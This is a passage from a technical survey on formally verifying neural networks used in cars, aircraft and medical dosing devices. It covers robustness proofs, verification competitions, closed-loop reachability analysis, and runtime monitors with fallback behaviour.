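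1. Translate the trained network into the model checker's language, and confirm that it still gives the right labels without noise.
2. Choose a wide range of noise, as a percentage of each input, and have the model checker search for a combination that changes the label.
3. If it finds one, record it and narrow the range. If none exists, the range is within the noise tolerance for that input.
4. Repeat for every sample.

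Noise of up to ±11% did not change the label of any correctly classified test sample. Some samples were close to a class boundary and were misclassified at slightly higher noise, while others kept their label at 50% noise.

In the recorded counterexamples, noise was also more likely to change the label of one type of leukaemia than the other, and about 70% of the training samples were of the more robust type. Naseer and colleagues interpret this as training bias. That is plausible, though with so few samples the less robust type might also be harder to recognise for other reasons. None of the counterexamples raised the fifth input, while noise on the second input caused misclassification mostly by raising it. A designer could use such a result to decide which sensors need to be precise, but it is only suggestive because the researchers did not collect every counterexample.

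The 11% figure is also limited because the model checker considered only whole percentages, so the result does not strictly cover noise of 10.5%. Whole percentages give 23 possible values for each of five inputs, or about 6.4 million combinations per sample, which an ordinary computer could try one by one. On the same grid, the meal detector that reads 32 quantities would have about 4 × 10⁴³ combinations, too many for brute force.

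Model checking also became harder as networks grew. In *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (2023), Naseer, Hasan and Shafique reduced the number of states and divided the input region into segments. This let them analyse networks for medical data, including heart disease data, and the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, roughly 80 times as many as the leukaemia network. This is a big improvement for model checking, but networks that process camera images are still far larger.

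### Proofs that allow tolerable errors

Local robustness counts every change of label as a failure, including a change from "cat" to "dog". *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) relaxes this by letting the analyst group the classes. The network's output then has to stay within a group of tolerable answers. Local robustness is the special case where the group contains only one class.

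Their example is a road sign with a disturbed patch. Bound propagation gives the "stop" score a range of 1 to 3 and the "yield" score a range of 2 to 4. These ranges overlap, so either sign might score highest, and an ordinary verifier would have to split the problem. If the score for a 50 mph limit lies between −1 and 1.5, that sign can never score highest, because "yield" always scores at least 2. If the same holds for all the other signs, the verifier has already proved that the answer will be "stop" or "yield". An analyst who puts both in a group of critical signs can accept that result.

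Whether the confusion is safe to accept depends on what the decision component does at a "yield" sign. Marzari and colleagues suggest that the car could slow down and stop for either sign, which would make the confusion harmless but cause some needless stops. They acknowledge that the groups reflect the analyst's judgement, a weakness the method shares with severity matrices. Still, proving that the network makes no severe errors is much more useful than trying and failing to prove that it makes no errors at all.

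The experiments tested three levels of grouping on 50 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, with a limit of 100 seconds per image. They used α,β-CROWN, a tool that combines linear bounds with branch and bound.

| Disturbance | Errors allowed | Proved | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | None | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| 1/255 | Within a category, such as mammals | 48 | 2 | 0 |
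| 1/255 | Within animals or within vehicles | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/255 | None | 27 | 11 | 12 |
| 2/255 | Within a category, such as mammals | 36 | 6 | 8 |
| 2/255 | Within animals or within vehicles | 45 | 1 | 4 |

At 2/255, the looser requirement raised the number of proofs from 27 to 45 and cut the timeouts from 12 to 4. Both problems are NP-complete, so the new one is as hard as the old one in the worst case, but it was often easier on these images. The hierarchy puts "horse" under both mammals and land vehicles, so it would allow the network to label a car as a horse. A car maker would probably want to group the classes differently.

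A second experiment used a simulated robot that must follow a person without hitting them. Its network receives depth images and sets the robot's speed and turning rate. The researchers defined a strict range of safe speeds and a looser range of tolerable ones. They then disturbed the images in three ways: a bright patch, slight noise across the whole image, and a patch in which each pixel had a 30% chance of turning black, as if part of the sensor had failed.

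The robot should have backed away when a person walked towards it. With the bright patch or the noise, its movement was still tolerable, but with the failed sensor patch its speed was unsafe. A yes-or-no check would have rejected all three. From the ranking, an engineer would know to start with the sensor failure. The evidence is weaker than for the images because the tool for this experiment comes from earlier work on guarantees that hold only with a stated probability.

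### What current tools can handle

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verification tools every year in VNN-COMP, a competition with common file formats, time limits and hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN solved the most problems in the main track. It settled 2,575, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples, and gave no wrong answers. The runner-up, NeuralSAT, settled 2,437. The leading tools have converged on the same method, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors.

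α,β-CROWN won again in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 553 networks and 3,618 problems, of which these give an idea of the range:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Two safety conditions hold in every state within stated limits |
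| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Rules about the turn advice hold over ranges of flight situations |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Local robustness at 1/255 |
| German road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | Local robustness at 1 to 15 brightness steps |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Local robustness |
| VGG16 | 138 million | About 150,000 | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

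Inclusion in this table does not mean that the tools solve every problem in the row. Network size is also a poor guide to difficulty, since proving a result for changes to one pixel can be easier with a huge network than proving it for changes to every pixel with a modest one. Some of the networks are simplified. The road-sign networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1, and the vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of their images correctly. For a problem based on the object detector YOLO, the researchers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and used images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to be proved there is closer to what a car needs, because it requires that at least one predicted box still finds the object.

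The clearest picture of what the tools can prove comes from networks that developers trained to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks and allowed 1,000 seconds per image. Four of them are:

| Images and disturbance | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
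| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Even the best of these networks lacks a proof for a third of the images, although people would barely notice the disturbance. Provability also reduces accuracy. Sikar and colleagues reached 99.04% on the same kind of images with a network that had no guarantee. For a perception component, losing 15 percentage points of accuracy to gain proofs against tiny disturbances would not be worthwhile.

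The timeouts also affect the choice between networks. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but if every image that timed out were robust, it would reach 74.6%, against 72.6% for the standard network. Nobody can tell which network is more robust until the tools get faster.

Verification tools can themselves be wrong. SobolBox, which samples inputs and reports a property as true if its search suggests no violation, gave 55 incorrect or unsupported answers in 2025. Its developer describes such answers as high-confidence but unsound. Even a thorough search can miss a violation, so it is not a proof. Rounding can also cause errors in sound methods. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another. A sensible precaution is to require a margin far enough above zero that rounding in the car's computer cannot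 eliminate it. The organisers would eventually like every tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. This seems even more worthwhile now that the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, was written largely by an AI coding assistant.

### Rain and loose electrodes

Critics most often object that local robustness covers the wrong disturbances. Fog brightens a whole image by far more than two steps in 255, and a loose electrode can obscure a heartbeat with noise. In the Berlin study of wearable defibrillators, such artefacts caused nearly all the false alarms. A proof that covers only tiny changes would not apply to most of them.

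Raising ε until it covers fog does not work. Setting ε = 0.5 allows any image to be changed to a uniform mid-grey. No network can then be robust on both a picture of a pedestrian and a picture of an empty road, because it would have to give the same grey image two different labels.

A better approach is to describe the disturbance by a few numbers and let only those vary. Suppose a loose electrode shifts all 500 measurements in a stretch of heart trace by the same amount d. An engineer can add a layer in front of the network that takes d as its input and produces the 500 shifted measurements. The verifier then searches one range instead of 500, and d can be large without allowing every other distortion.

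Several competition problems work this way. In one, a generator network draws a camera image of a vehicle from five numbers, one for its distance and four for the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the original distance. Another problem covers all the views that a camera sees as it moves or turns slightly. The movement is only about a hundredth of a millimetre, so the tools are still far from covering the movement that a bumpy road causes. The proof also applies only to the disturbance as modelled. If the generator draws unrealistic rain, the guarantee may not hold in real rain.

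### Untested inputs and missing formulas

A proof of local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one image. Even if 10,000 test images have such proofs, the car's next image of a pedestrian will almost certainly fall outside all of those neighbourhoods. If the test images are a fair sample of what the car will meet, certified accuracy gives a statistical estimate, but not a proof, of how often the property will hold in future.

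A verifier can cover the whole input range of a controller with few inputs. Verifiers do this in the safety-certificate problems, which have up to six variables, and come close for ACAS Xu. Insulin controllers also look like promising candidates. AIDANET's small network is 11 kilobytes, which at four bytes per parameter is under 3,000 parameters, fewer than an ACAS Xu network has. A rule such as "give no automatic dose when glucose is below 70 mg/dL" is easy to write down, and a proof that the network follows it would cover glucose histories that never occurred in the trial. Developers could also enforce such a rule with a separate check while the pump is running, which may be simpler.

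Camera networks are harder to specify, since nobody can write a formula for "looks like a pedestrian". Local robustness uses a human label for one image and assumes that it also applies to very similar images. Some other properties need no definition of the object either. In a set of problems from Collins Aerospace, networks estimate how long an aircraft part will last, and the verifier checks that the estimate moves in the right direction as the sensor readings change. For a car, an engineer might require that a detector's distance estimate never increases as an obstacle gets closer.

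A generator network can replace the missing formula. In the drawn-vehicle problem, "a vehicle 20 metres ahead" means whatever the generator draws when the distance is set to 20. This makes the requirement precise enough to prove. But the generator also learned from examples, so it may leave out the same rare cases that the detector never saw. Engineers can instead avoid the definition by stating the requirement for the whole vehicle, but the verifier then needs a model of how the vehicle moves and what its sensors would measure on the way.

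## Verifying the network together with the car or patient it controls

A car can leave its lane even if its network measures everything correctly. Suppose a lane-keeping car measures its distance from the lane centre perfectly, and at each step the controller moves the car back towards the centre by 2.5 times that distance. Each correction is in the right direction but too large, so a car that starts 1 metre to the right of the centre is 1.5 metres to the left after one step and 2.25 metres to the right after two.

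If the controller corrects by half the measured distance instead, the car settles near the centre even when the measurements are slightly wrong, because each new measurement lets the controller correct the remaining error. Engineers cannot distinguish the behaviour of these two cars with a proof about the network alone. They have to verify the network together with a model of how the car moves.

### Enclosing every possible next state

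The usual method is reachability analysis, which Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe as finding out whether a system can ever get from one state to another, such as an undesirable one. The reachable set contains all the states that a system can get into from given starting states. An engineer encloses it step by step:

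1. Describe the starting states as a set, such as every position within 1 metre of the lane centre.
2. Compute a set that contains every possible next state, for every state in the current set and every permitted measurement error.
3. Check whether the new set contains an unsafe state. If it doesn't, the system is safe for this step.
4. Use the new set as the current one and repeat.

For the car that corrects by half the measured distance, let the measurement be x + e, where the error e is at most 0.2 metres either way. The next position is

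x′ = x − 0.5 × (x + e) = 0.5x − 0.5e.

If x starts within ±1, then x′ is within ±(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2), or ±0.6. The next two steps give ±0.4 and ±0.3, and the bound keeps shrinking towards ±0.2. It never gets smaller than that, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 is 0.2 again.

The calculation for the first step is enough to prove that a car starting within ±1 stays there at every later step. After one step the car is within ±0.6, which is still within ±1, so the same calculation applies again. A set that the system can never leave once inside is called an invariant. Without one, a proof usually covers only the number of steps the engineer has computed.

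### Measurement errors and missed objects

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) uses the same x + e to verify a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. A network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A short formula turns both estimates into a steering command. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 metres from the centreline within 20 seconds.

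The researchers measured the network's errors on simulated runway images rather than analysing the network itself. They chose a bound on the errors and calculated what would happen if the worst error within that bound occurred at every moment. The aircraft stayed on the runway with a bound that covered 99.68% of the measured errors. With a bound that covered 99.7%, it could leave the runway, although some other settings of the steering formula were still safe.

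If the network made ten estimates a second and its errors were independent, the remaining 0.32% would put at least one error outside the bound in about 47% of 20-second runs. The proof does not apply to those runs. Still, one such error would seldom push the aircraft off the runway, since the analysis is pessimistic in assuming the worst error all the time.

Random testing, by contrast, can miss unsafe states. In a second study, Lin and colleagues analysed a rover whose position estimate gets worse the longer it drives with its headlights off. They ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from each starting state, but missed many unsafe states that the worst-case calculation found. A crash may require a long run of errors in the same direction, and random errors mostly cancel out.

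A small bound on e does not cover a missed object. Suppose a stationary car is 30 metres ahead and the detector misses it. The decision component then acts as if the road were clear to the limit of the sensor's range. If that limit is 100 metres, e is 70 metres. An engineer could raise the bound to 70 metres, but this would allow a car 5 metres ahead to appear 75 metres away at every step, and hardly any controller that drives at a useful speed would pass. A wrong label is even harder to express as e, because there is no distance in metres between "pedestrian" and "lamp post". It can also change which rule the software uses to predict movement, as it did in Tempe.

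A better model represents misses separately. Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s, can first detect a stationary vehicle at 40 metres and brakes at 6 m/s². It needs 15² / (2 × 6), or about 19 metres, to stop, so it can travel about 21 metres before it has to brake. That takes 1.4 seconds, or 14 steps of 0.1 seconds. The engineer can then prove that the car stops in time as long as the detector never misses the vehicle for more than 14 steps in a row. Testers can check that assumption on recordings, and the 16-second miss that Kaul and colleagues described would have violated it.

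### Why the computed sets grow too large

For most systems, a tool can only compute a set that contains every reachable state and some unreachable ones. A safety proof based on this over-approximation is still valid, but the extra states can make a safe system look unsafe, and the approximation error can grow with every step.

In the lane-keeping example, suppose a tool bounds the car's position and correction separately. The position is within ±1 and the correction, 0.5 × (x + e), is within ±0.6, so the tool calculates that the next position is within ±1.6. This range is too wide because the tool, like interval bounds inside a network, combines values that cannot occur together, here the position of a car at the far right and the correction for a car at the far left.

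| Step | Bound that keeps the link between position and correction (m) | Bound that ignores it (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.6 | ±1.6 |
| 2 | ±0.4 | ±2.5 |
| 3 | ±0.3 | ±3.85 |
| Eventually | ±0.2 | No limit |

Good tools therefore keep track of how the network's action depends on the state. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) show how to treat the network and the equations of motion as a single function and compute linear bounds on it. They use alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the competitions for verifying networks on their own. The tool can also check a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until the system reaches its target. With such a function, engineers can show that the system settles without following it step by step.

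Other tools represent the sets differently. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which describe a set as a centre plus variations that the position and the action can share. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach describe the motion with Taylor models, each a polynomial plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. CROWN-Reach also applies branch and bound to the starting set.

The excess can still grow as the time horizon lengthens. Lin and colleagues compared their method with an established tool, NNV, on a rover that must avoid one obstacle. Each method computed the set of starting states from which a collision might be possible. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while their method took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor.

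Their method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, avoids much of the build-up because it computes a safety margin at each point of a grid of states instead of passing boxes from step to step. Its main weakness is the size of the grid. With 100 values for each of the rover's three variables, the grid has a million points, and each further variable at the same resolution would multiply that total by 100.

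### Driving problems in the closed-loop competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition that does for closed loops roughly what VNN-COMP does for networks on their own, though its organisers aim to survey the tools and not to rank them. The 2024 edition, described in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024), found that some tools had become up to ten times as fast in a year on some problems. According to Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, four tools worked on 12 problems in 2026, the same 12 as the year before. These are four of them:

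| Problem | Network | Timing | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Five layers of 20 units | 5 s, with a new action every 0.1 s | Keep a safe distance when the car ahead brakes |
| Car driving to a target | One hidden layer of 500 units | 10 s, with a new action every 0.2 s | Reach a small target region |
| Cart steadied by a rotating weight | Three hidden layers of 20 units | 5 s, with a new action every 0.5 s | Reach a target region |
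| Aircraft collision avoidance | Nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 units | New advice every second | Avoid a near mid-air collision |

The cruise-control network has fewer than 2,000 parameters, far fewer than the image networks in VNN-COMP. But a closed-loop tool has to bound the network 50 times in a row, and any looseness in the bounds at one step carries over into the next. The problem is also narrow. The car starts at a speed between 30 and 30.2 m/s, with a gap of 79 to 100 metres, and the car ahead performs one specified braking manoeuvre. The network receives the exact distance and speeds, so the proof assumes that perception has succeeded.

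The aircraft problem is the closest to misclassification because its networks choose among nine classes of advice, such as "do not climb". The previous advice determines which of the nine networks runs next. If the computed set crosses the boundary between two classes, the pilot might receive either advice, so the tool has to follow both. In the worst case, the number of branches multiplies at every step. A driving system that chooses between labels creates the same difficulty, but numerical errors in a distance do not.

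### Putting a camera in the loop

Verifying a car that steers from camera images requires working out which images its camera could capture from each position. No simple formula gives these images, so researchers use a generator network to produce them, as in the VNN-COMP problem with generated images of vehicles.

In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) present SEVIN, a system for verifying neural networks that steer a car from camera images. They drove a simulated car round a track and recorded its camera images and steering. They then trained a network to compress each image of 80 by 64 pixels into eight numbers and to redraw the image from them. They marked out regions of this eight-number space that correspond to ranges of steering, such as right turns, and connected the part that redraws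 images to the steering network. A verification tool could then check whether every point in the right-turn region leads to a right turn by searching over eight numbers instead of 5,120 pixels.

Two steering networks were tested on two safety requirements (never steer left in a right turn, and never steer right in a left turn) and three requirements on the amount of steering. With normal images, both networks met all five, and each proof took less than a second. With brightness between 80% and 120% of normal, the smaller network (NvidiaNet) failed one of the requirements on the amount of steering. The larger one (ResNet18) met all five between 60% and 140%, but failed two between 50% and 150%, including a safety requirement. Checking the safety requirements directly on the pixels took 3 to 5 seconds, roughly ten times as long.

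These results are only indirect evidence of safe driving. SEVIN has no model of the car's motion, so it checks single steering decisions, not whether the car stays on the track. Parameshwaran and Wang leave that second check to future work. They also assume that the redrawn images lead to almost the same steering as the originals, and aim for a difference of about 1%. The images were processed to keep little more than the lane markings, so even a proof that covers every point in a region does not show how the network responds to pedestrians.

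*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses the network in a closed loop with the system it controls. In one experiment, a simulated car approaches a stopped vehicle from 6 to 8 metres away at 6 to 6.4 m/s. A small network sets the brakes based on the camera image. A second network generates that image, at 96 by 96 pixels, from the car's distance and speed. The tool can therefore calculate the image, the braking and the car's next state at each of 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. The car must not hit the vehicle and must end up no more than 3.5 metres from it.

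The more precise methods took much longer. Each method below bounded the safety margin (how far the car is from breaking the requirement) for the same ten starting regions, and a narrower range is more precise.

| Method | Average width of the range (m) | Average time per region (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 1.96 | 0.13 |
| Linear bounds, faster version | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| Linear bounds, more precise version | 0.23 | 98 |
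| Star sets, another way of describing sets | 0.21 | 149 |

To cover all the starting states, the researchers used the faster linear bounds and kept splitting undecided regions, choosing each split to separate states in which the controller would act differently. After 800 seconds and about 13,000 checks, the tool had classified 44% of the starting set as safe or unsafe, leaving 56% undecided. Splitting every region evenly left 87% undecided. About 78% of the excess came from the image-drawing and braking networks and the rest from the equations of motion, so a better model of the car would help less than tighter bounds on the networks.

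The network that draws images produces exactly one image for each distance and speed. This keeps the reachable sets small but leaves out every other way the same scene could look, for example at dusk. Geng and colleagues state that their certificates hold only for the system with drawn images. They found that this system differed from the original simulation by an average of 4.45% of each variable's range.

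### An antibiotic dose with no time limit

Many medical controllers do not use camera images, which makes proofs that cover longer periods possible. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that holds for unlimited time for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little may not cure the infection. The network reads the drug concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, and gives a dose every 12 hours.

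The patient model treats the body as one container. Each dose enters the blood gradually, and the body removes the drug at a rate proportional to its concentration. The concentration due to a single dose therefore rises to a peak and then falls. The researchers required the network to satisfy

current concentration + peak rise from the new dose ≤ safe limit

for every concentration up to the limit and every temperature, cell count, age and weight in a stated range.

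The peak rise in drug concentration is proportional to the dose. Suppose an invented patient has a blood-and-tissue volume of 50 litres, an absorption rate of 1 per hour and a removal rate of 0.1 per hour. The peak rise then comes after 2.6 hours, and each 100 mg adds about 1.55 mg per litre. If the limit is 40 mg per litre and the current concentration is 30, the network may give at most 10 / 1.55 × 100, or about 646 mg. The true peak after that dose would be only about 35 mg per litre, because the body removes some of the old drug while it absorbs the new dose. The requirement is therefore stricter than necessary, but simple enough for a network verifier to check.

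The bound for unlimited time follows by induction, in which each dose hands its guarantee on to the next:

1. Before a dose, the concentration is at or below the limit.
2. The network's dose adds no more than the remaining room, even at its peak.
3. Earlier doses have already peaked, since doses are further apart than the time to peak, so their contribution only falls.
4. The total therefore stays at or below the limit until the next dose, when step 1 is true again.

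A network verifier called Marabou checked the requirement on the network. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, checked the induction. Both programs are needed because Marabou can handle only linear conditions, while the patient model contains exponentials. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that Rocq accepts Marabou's answer without a proof that it can check, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the result.

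The training data came from 50 simulated patients, dosed by a fixed rule for 24 days. The overdose proof covers every input in the stated ranges, however the network was trained. But there is no evidence that the network would cure anyone, because the data were simulated and the researchers did not evaluate its treatment performance. The proof does not show this either, since a controller that gave almost no drug would also satisfy the requirement.

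The patient model is a more serious limitation. It assumes that patients swallow the drug, but doctors normally give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The network also receives the concentration that the model calculates, with no measurement error. The total in the theorem includes only the controller's own doses. It leaves out any drug already in the blood, even though that drug affects the first dose. This could make a difference only if the patient has already started treatment.

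### From antibiotics to insulin pumps

A hospital antibiotic controller is not a wearable, but the idea of leaving enough room for the full effect of each dose carries over to insulin. A pump could require that

glucose − 40 × (active insulin + new dose) ≥ 70,

for a wearer whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL per unit. Active insulin is insulin from earlier doses that has not yet taken effect. At a glucose of 180 with 1 unit active, the largest permitted dose is 1.75 units. Like the antibiotic requirement, this is linear in the dose, so a network verifier could check it.

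The induction works less well for an insulin pump. A pump doses every few minutes, long before the previous dose has peaked, so the third step of the antibiotic proof fails unless the pump keeps an accurate count of active insulin. Exercise can also lower glucose without any action by the pump, so the wearer could drop below 70 even if every dose met the requirement. This problem doesn't arise with vancomycin, which enters the blood only through doses.

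Sensor errors raise the same problem as missed objects. If the reading can be off by 20 mg/dL, the pump can subtract 20 from it, which reduces the largest dose to 1.25 units. But the false reading in the earlier example, 180 instead of 100, is off by 80, and subtracting 80 would prevent any dose. A margin wide enough for a failing sensor would leave the wearer with high glucose most of the time.

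Meals are even harder to handle, because a meal with 50 grams of carbohydrate might need 5 units of insulin, which the requirement forbids at a glucose of 180 unless it also accounts for the rise expected from the food. If it does, the requirement permits an overdose when the system falsely detects a meal, because the expected rise never comes. The proof would have to assume that the meal detector is right, or limit how much insulin the pump may give based on the detector alone.

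### Checking a learned glucose model

All these calculations need a model of how glucose responds to insulin and food. Developers can train a neural network to predict it from a wearer's records, but the records can be misleading, because people usually take insulin when they eat. Suppose a wearer always takes 1 unit per 10 grams of carbohydrate. These two invented models then fit the records equally well:

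| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted change in glucose (mg/dL) | 4.5 × grams − 40 × units | 5 × units |
| 50 grams with 5 units | +25 | +25 |
| 2 units without food | −80 | +10 |

Model B has learned that insulin raises glucose. No accuracy test on these records would reveal the mistake, and a closed-loop proof based on Model B would certify an overdose as safe.

Engineers can also check the network against known physiology, without relying on the records. All else being equal, more insulin should never raise the prediction, and more carbohydrate should never lower it. To test the insulin rule, they give two copies of the network the same inputs, except that the second receives more insulin. They then use a verification tool to try to prove that the second prediction is never higher for any inputs in a realistic range, and Model B fails this test at once.

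Passing this test shows only that the model predicts the right direction of change. A model that predicted a fall of 4 mg/dL per unit would also pass, although it would badly underestimate the danger of a large dose. Engineers can tighten the check by requiring the effect of each unit to lie in a plausible range, such as 20 to 80 mg/dL for a particular wearer, but they must justify that range with data from that wearer.

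### Allowing for errors in the model

Every model of a road or a body is partly wrong, but engineers can account for some of that error in the proof. If wind and uneven ground can push the lane-keeping car up to 0.1 metres further off course at each step, the final bound grows from ±0.2 to ±0.4 metres. One of the ARCH-COMP problems includes a tiny disturbance of this kind, at most 0.0001 in the car's acceleration.

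The size of the disturbance has to come from measurements, which cover only the conditions in which they were taken. A bound measured on dry roads does not cover ice, and a wearer's response to insulin can change during an illness. Unlike a wrong label, an error in the model of the car or patient can often be detected quickly. A car can compare its actual position with the one the model predicted a moment earlier, and a pump can do the same with its next glucose readings if the sensor is working.

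## Detecting errors during operation and falling back safely

A runtime monitor checks a network's inputs or outputs during operation and can trigger a fallback, which is a simpler behaviour such as slowing down or giving only background insulin. A simple monitor compares a car's or pump's predictions with its next measurements. Monitoring is easier than proof in one respect, because a monitor only has to assess the input that has just arrived. But the correct answer isn't available to the monitor, so it has to rely on signs that tend to accompany errors.

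### Signs of a possible error

The simplest monitors check whether the system is still within its operational design domain, for example by comparing rainfall with a stated maximum. Networks fail within that domain too, so *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends also monitoring sensor data, data flow through the system, and the network's response time and outputs.

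An input unlike the training data is one sign that a network may make an error. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that records the range of values each unit inside the network produces on the training images. If a unit always stayed between 0 and 4.2 on those images but produces 6.8 on a new one, the monitor flags the new image as unfamiliar. Other monitors compress and redraw each image, then flag it if the copy is poor, because a program that has learned to redraw ordinary streets tends to redraw strange ones badly. SMIRK, an experimental emergency-braking system, also has a monitor for unfamiliar inputs.

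Low confidence is another sign. Most classifiers turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

probability of class i = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all classes).

If a network scores an object 4 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for lamp post, it gives "pedestrian" a probability of 94%. Scores of 2, 1.5 and 1 lower that to 51%. A monitor with a threshold of 80% would accept the first answer and reject the second. However, the probabilities always add up to 100% across the classes the network knows, so the network would have to divide 100% among pedestrian, cyclist and lamp post even if the object were a fallen tree. Ferreira and colleagues warn that networks can be wrong with 100% confidence.

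A monitor can also compare sensors. In the earlier example, a car needs about 19 metres to stop from 15 m/s. If the lidar measures an object 25 metres ahead and the camera network detects nothing, the monitor can slow the car without determining which is right. This works because lidar can measure distance without a trained network. A network's predicted class can rarely be checked this way, because no simple sensor can distinguish a 20 speed-limit sign from a 70. Voting among several networks is only a partial substitute for such a check.

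Even a single detector can give inconsistent outputs over time. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, describe a monitor that flags changes in an object's label and objects that disappear. It would presumably have flagged the pedestrian in Tempe, whose label changed repeatedly, but probably missed the phantom car that lasted 19 seconds, because that error was consistent.

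### Enforcing rules on the output

If an output breaks a stated rule, the monitor may be able to repair it. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) enforces rules that require a certain order among the class scores when the input meets a given condition. Under one rule for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, "clear of conflict", the advice that no turn is needed, must not get the lowest score when another aircraft is distant and much slower. Because the aircraft's position is uncertain, the system combines scores from several possible positions before it chooses a manoeuvre, so the whole order matters.

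The method adds a final layer to the network, which works as follows:

1. Find the rules whose conditions hold for this input. If the scores obey them all, change nothing.
2. Otherwise, look for an order of the classes that obeys them, preferring one that keeps the network's top class.
3. Rearrange the existing scores into that order.
4. If the rules contradict each other and no order obeys them all, give no answer.

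In this example, the network's scores break the rule about "clear of conflict":

| Advice | Network's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 100 | 300 |
| Weak left | 900 | 900 |
| Weak right | 300 | 140 |
| Strong left | 140 | 100 |
| Strong right | 500 | 500 |

"Weak left" is still the top class, but "clear of conflict" is no longer last. Of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 broke at least one rule before the researchers added the layer. The layer guaranteed that all 45 obeyed their rules.

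The layer added an average of 0.26 milliseconds per input for ACAS Xu and 0.82 milliseconds for an image classifier with about 24 million parameters. A car at 15 m/s travels about 1.2 centimetres in 0.82 milliseconds. The delay depends mainly on the number of classes rather than network size, so the method suits networks that are too large to verify. Leino and colleagues measured these times on a powerful desktop graphics card, and a pump's processor would take longer.

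The corrected networks lost no accuracy in the tests. In the ACAS Xu test, however, the labels came from the original networks, so those networks scored 100% by definition, and no input required a change to the top class. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the layer picks the right class when it has to replace one.

An output can satisfy every rule and still be wrong. Another ACAS Xu rule forbids "clear of conflict" as the top answer when an aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. "Weak left" satisfies that rule even if the situation calls for "strong right". The software must also be able to check the rule's condition, which is easy when the inputs are five numbers, as in ACAS Xu, but not when the condition is "if the image contains a pedestrian". A developer could write "if the lidar measures an object within 20 metres, 'empty road' must not score highest", but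 that rule doesn't work when the lidar fails.

The layer can also enforce local robustness. For a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide, Leino and colleagues required the same answer throughout a small region around each of 500 inputs. The original network met this requirement for 328 inputs, and the network with the layer met it for all 500. Like a proof of local robustness, this doesn't cover inputs outside those regions.

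### Unfamiliar inputs and actual errors

A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs does not necessarily detect errors. Dario and colleagues call unfamiliarity "at best, a rough proxy" for error, because a network can classify an unfamiliar image correctly and misclassify a familiar one. They have a separate category for monitors that try to predict whether a given network will fail on a given input.

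Suppose that 500 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and that 60 of the network's 100 errors are among them. A detector that flagged exactly those 500 images would catch 60 errors, miss the other 40 and reject 440 correct answers, yet it would get a perfect score on a test of recognising unfamiliar images.

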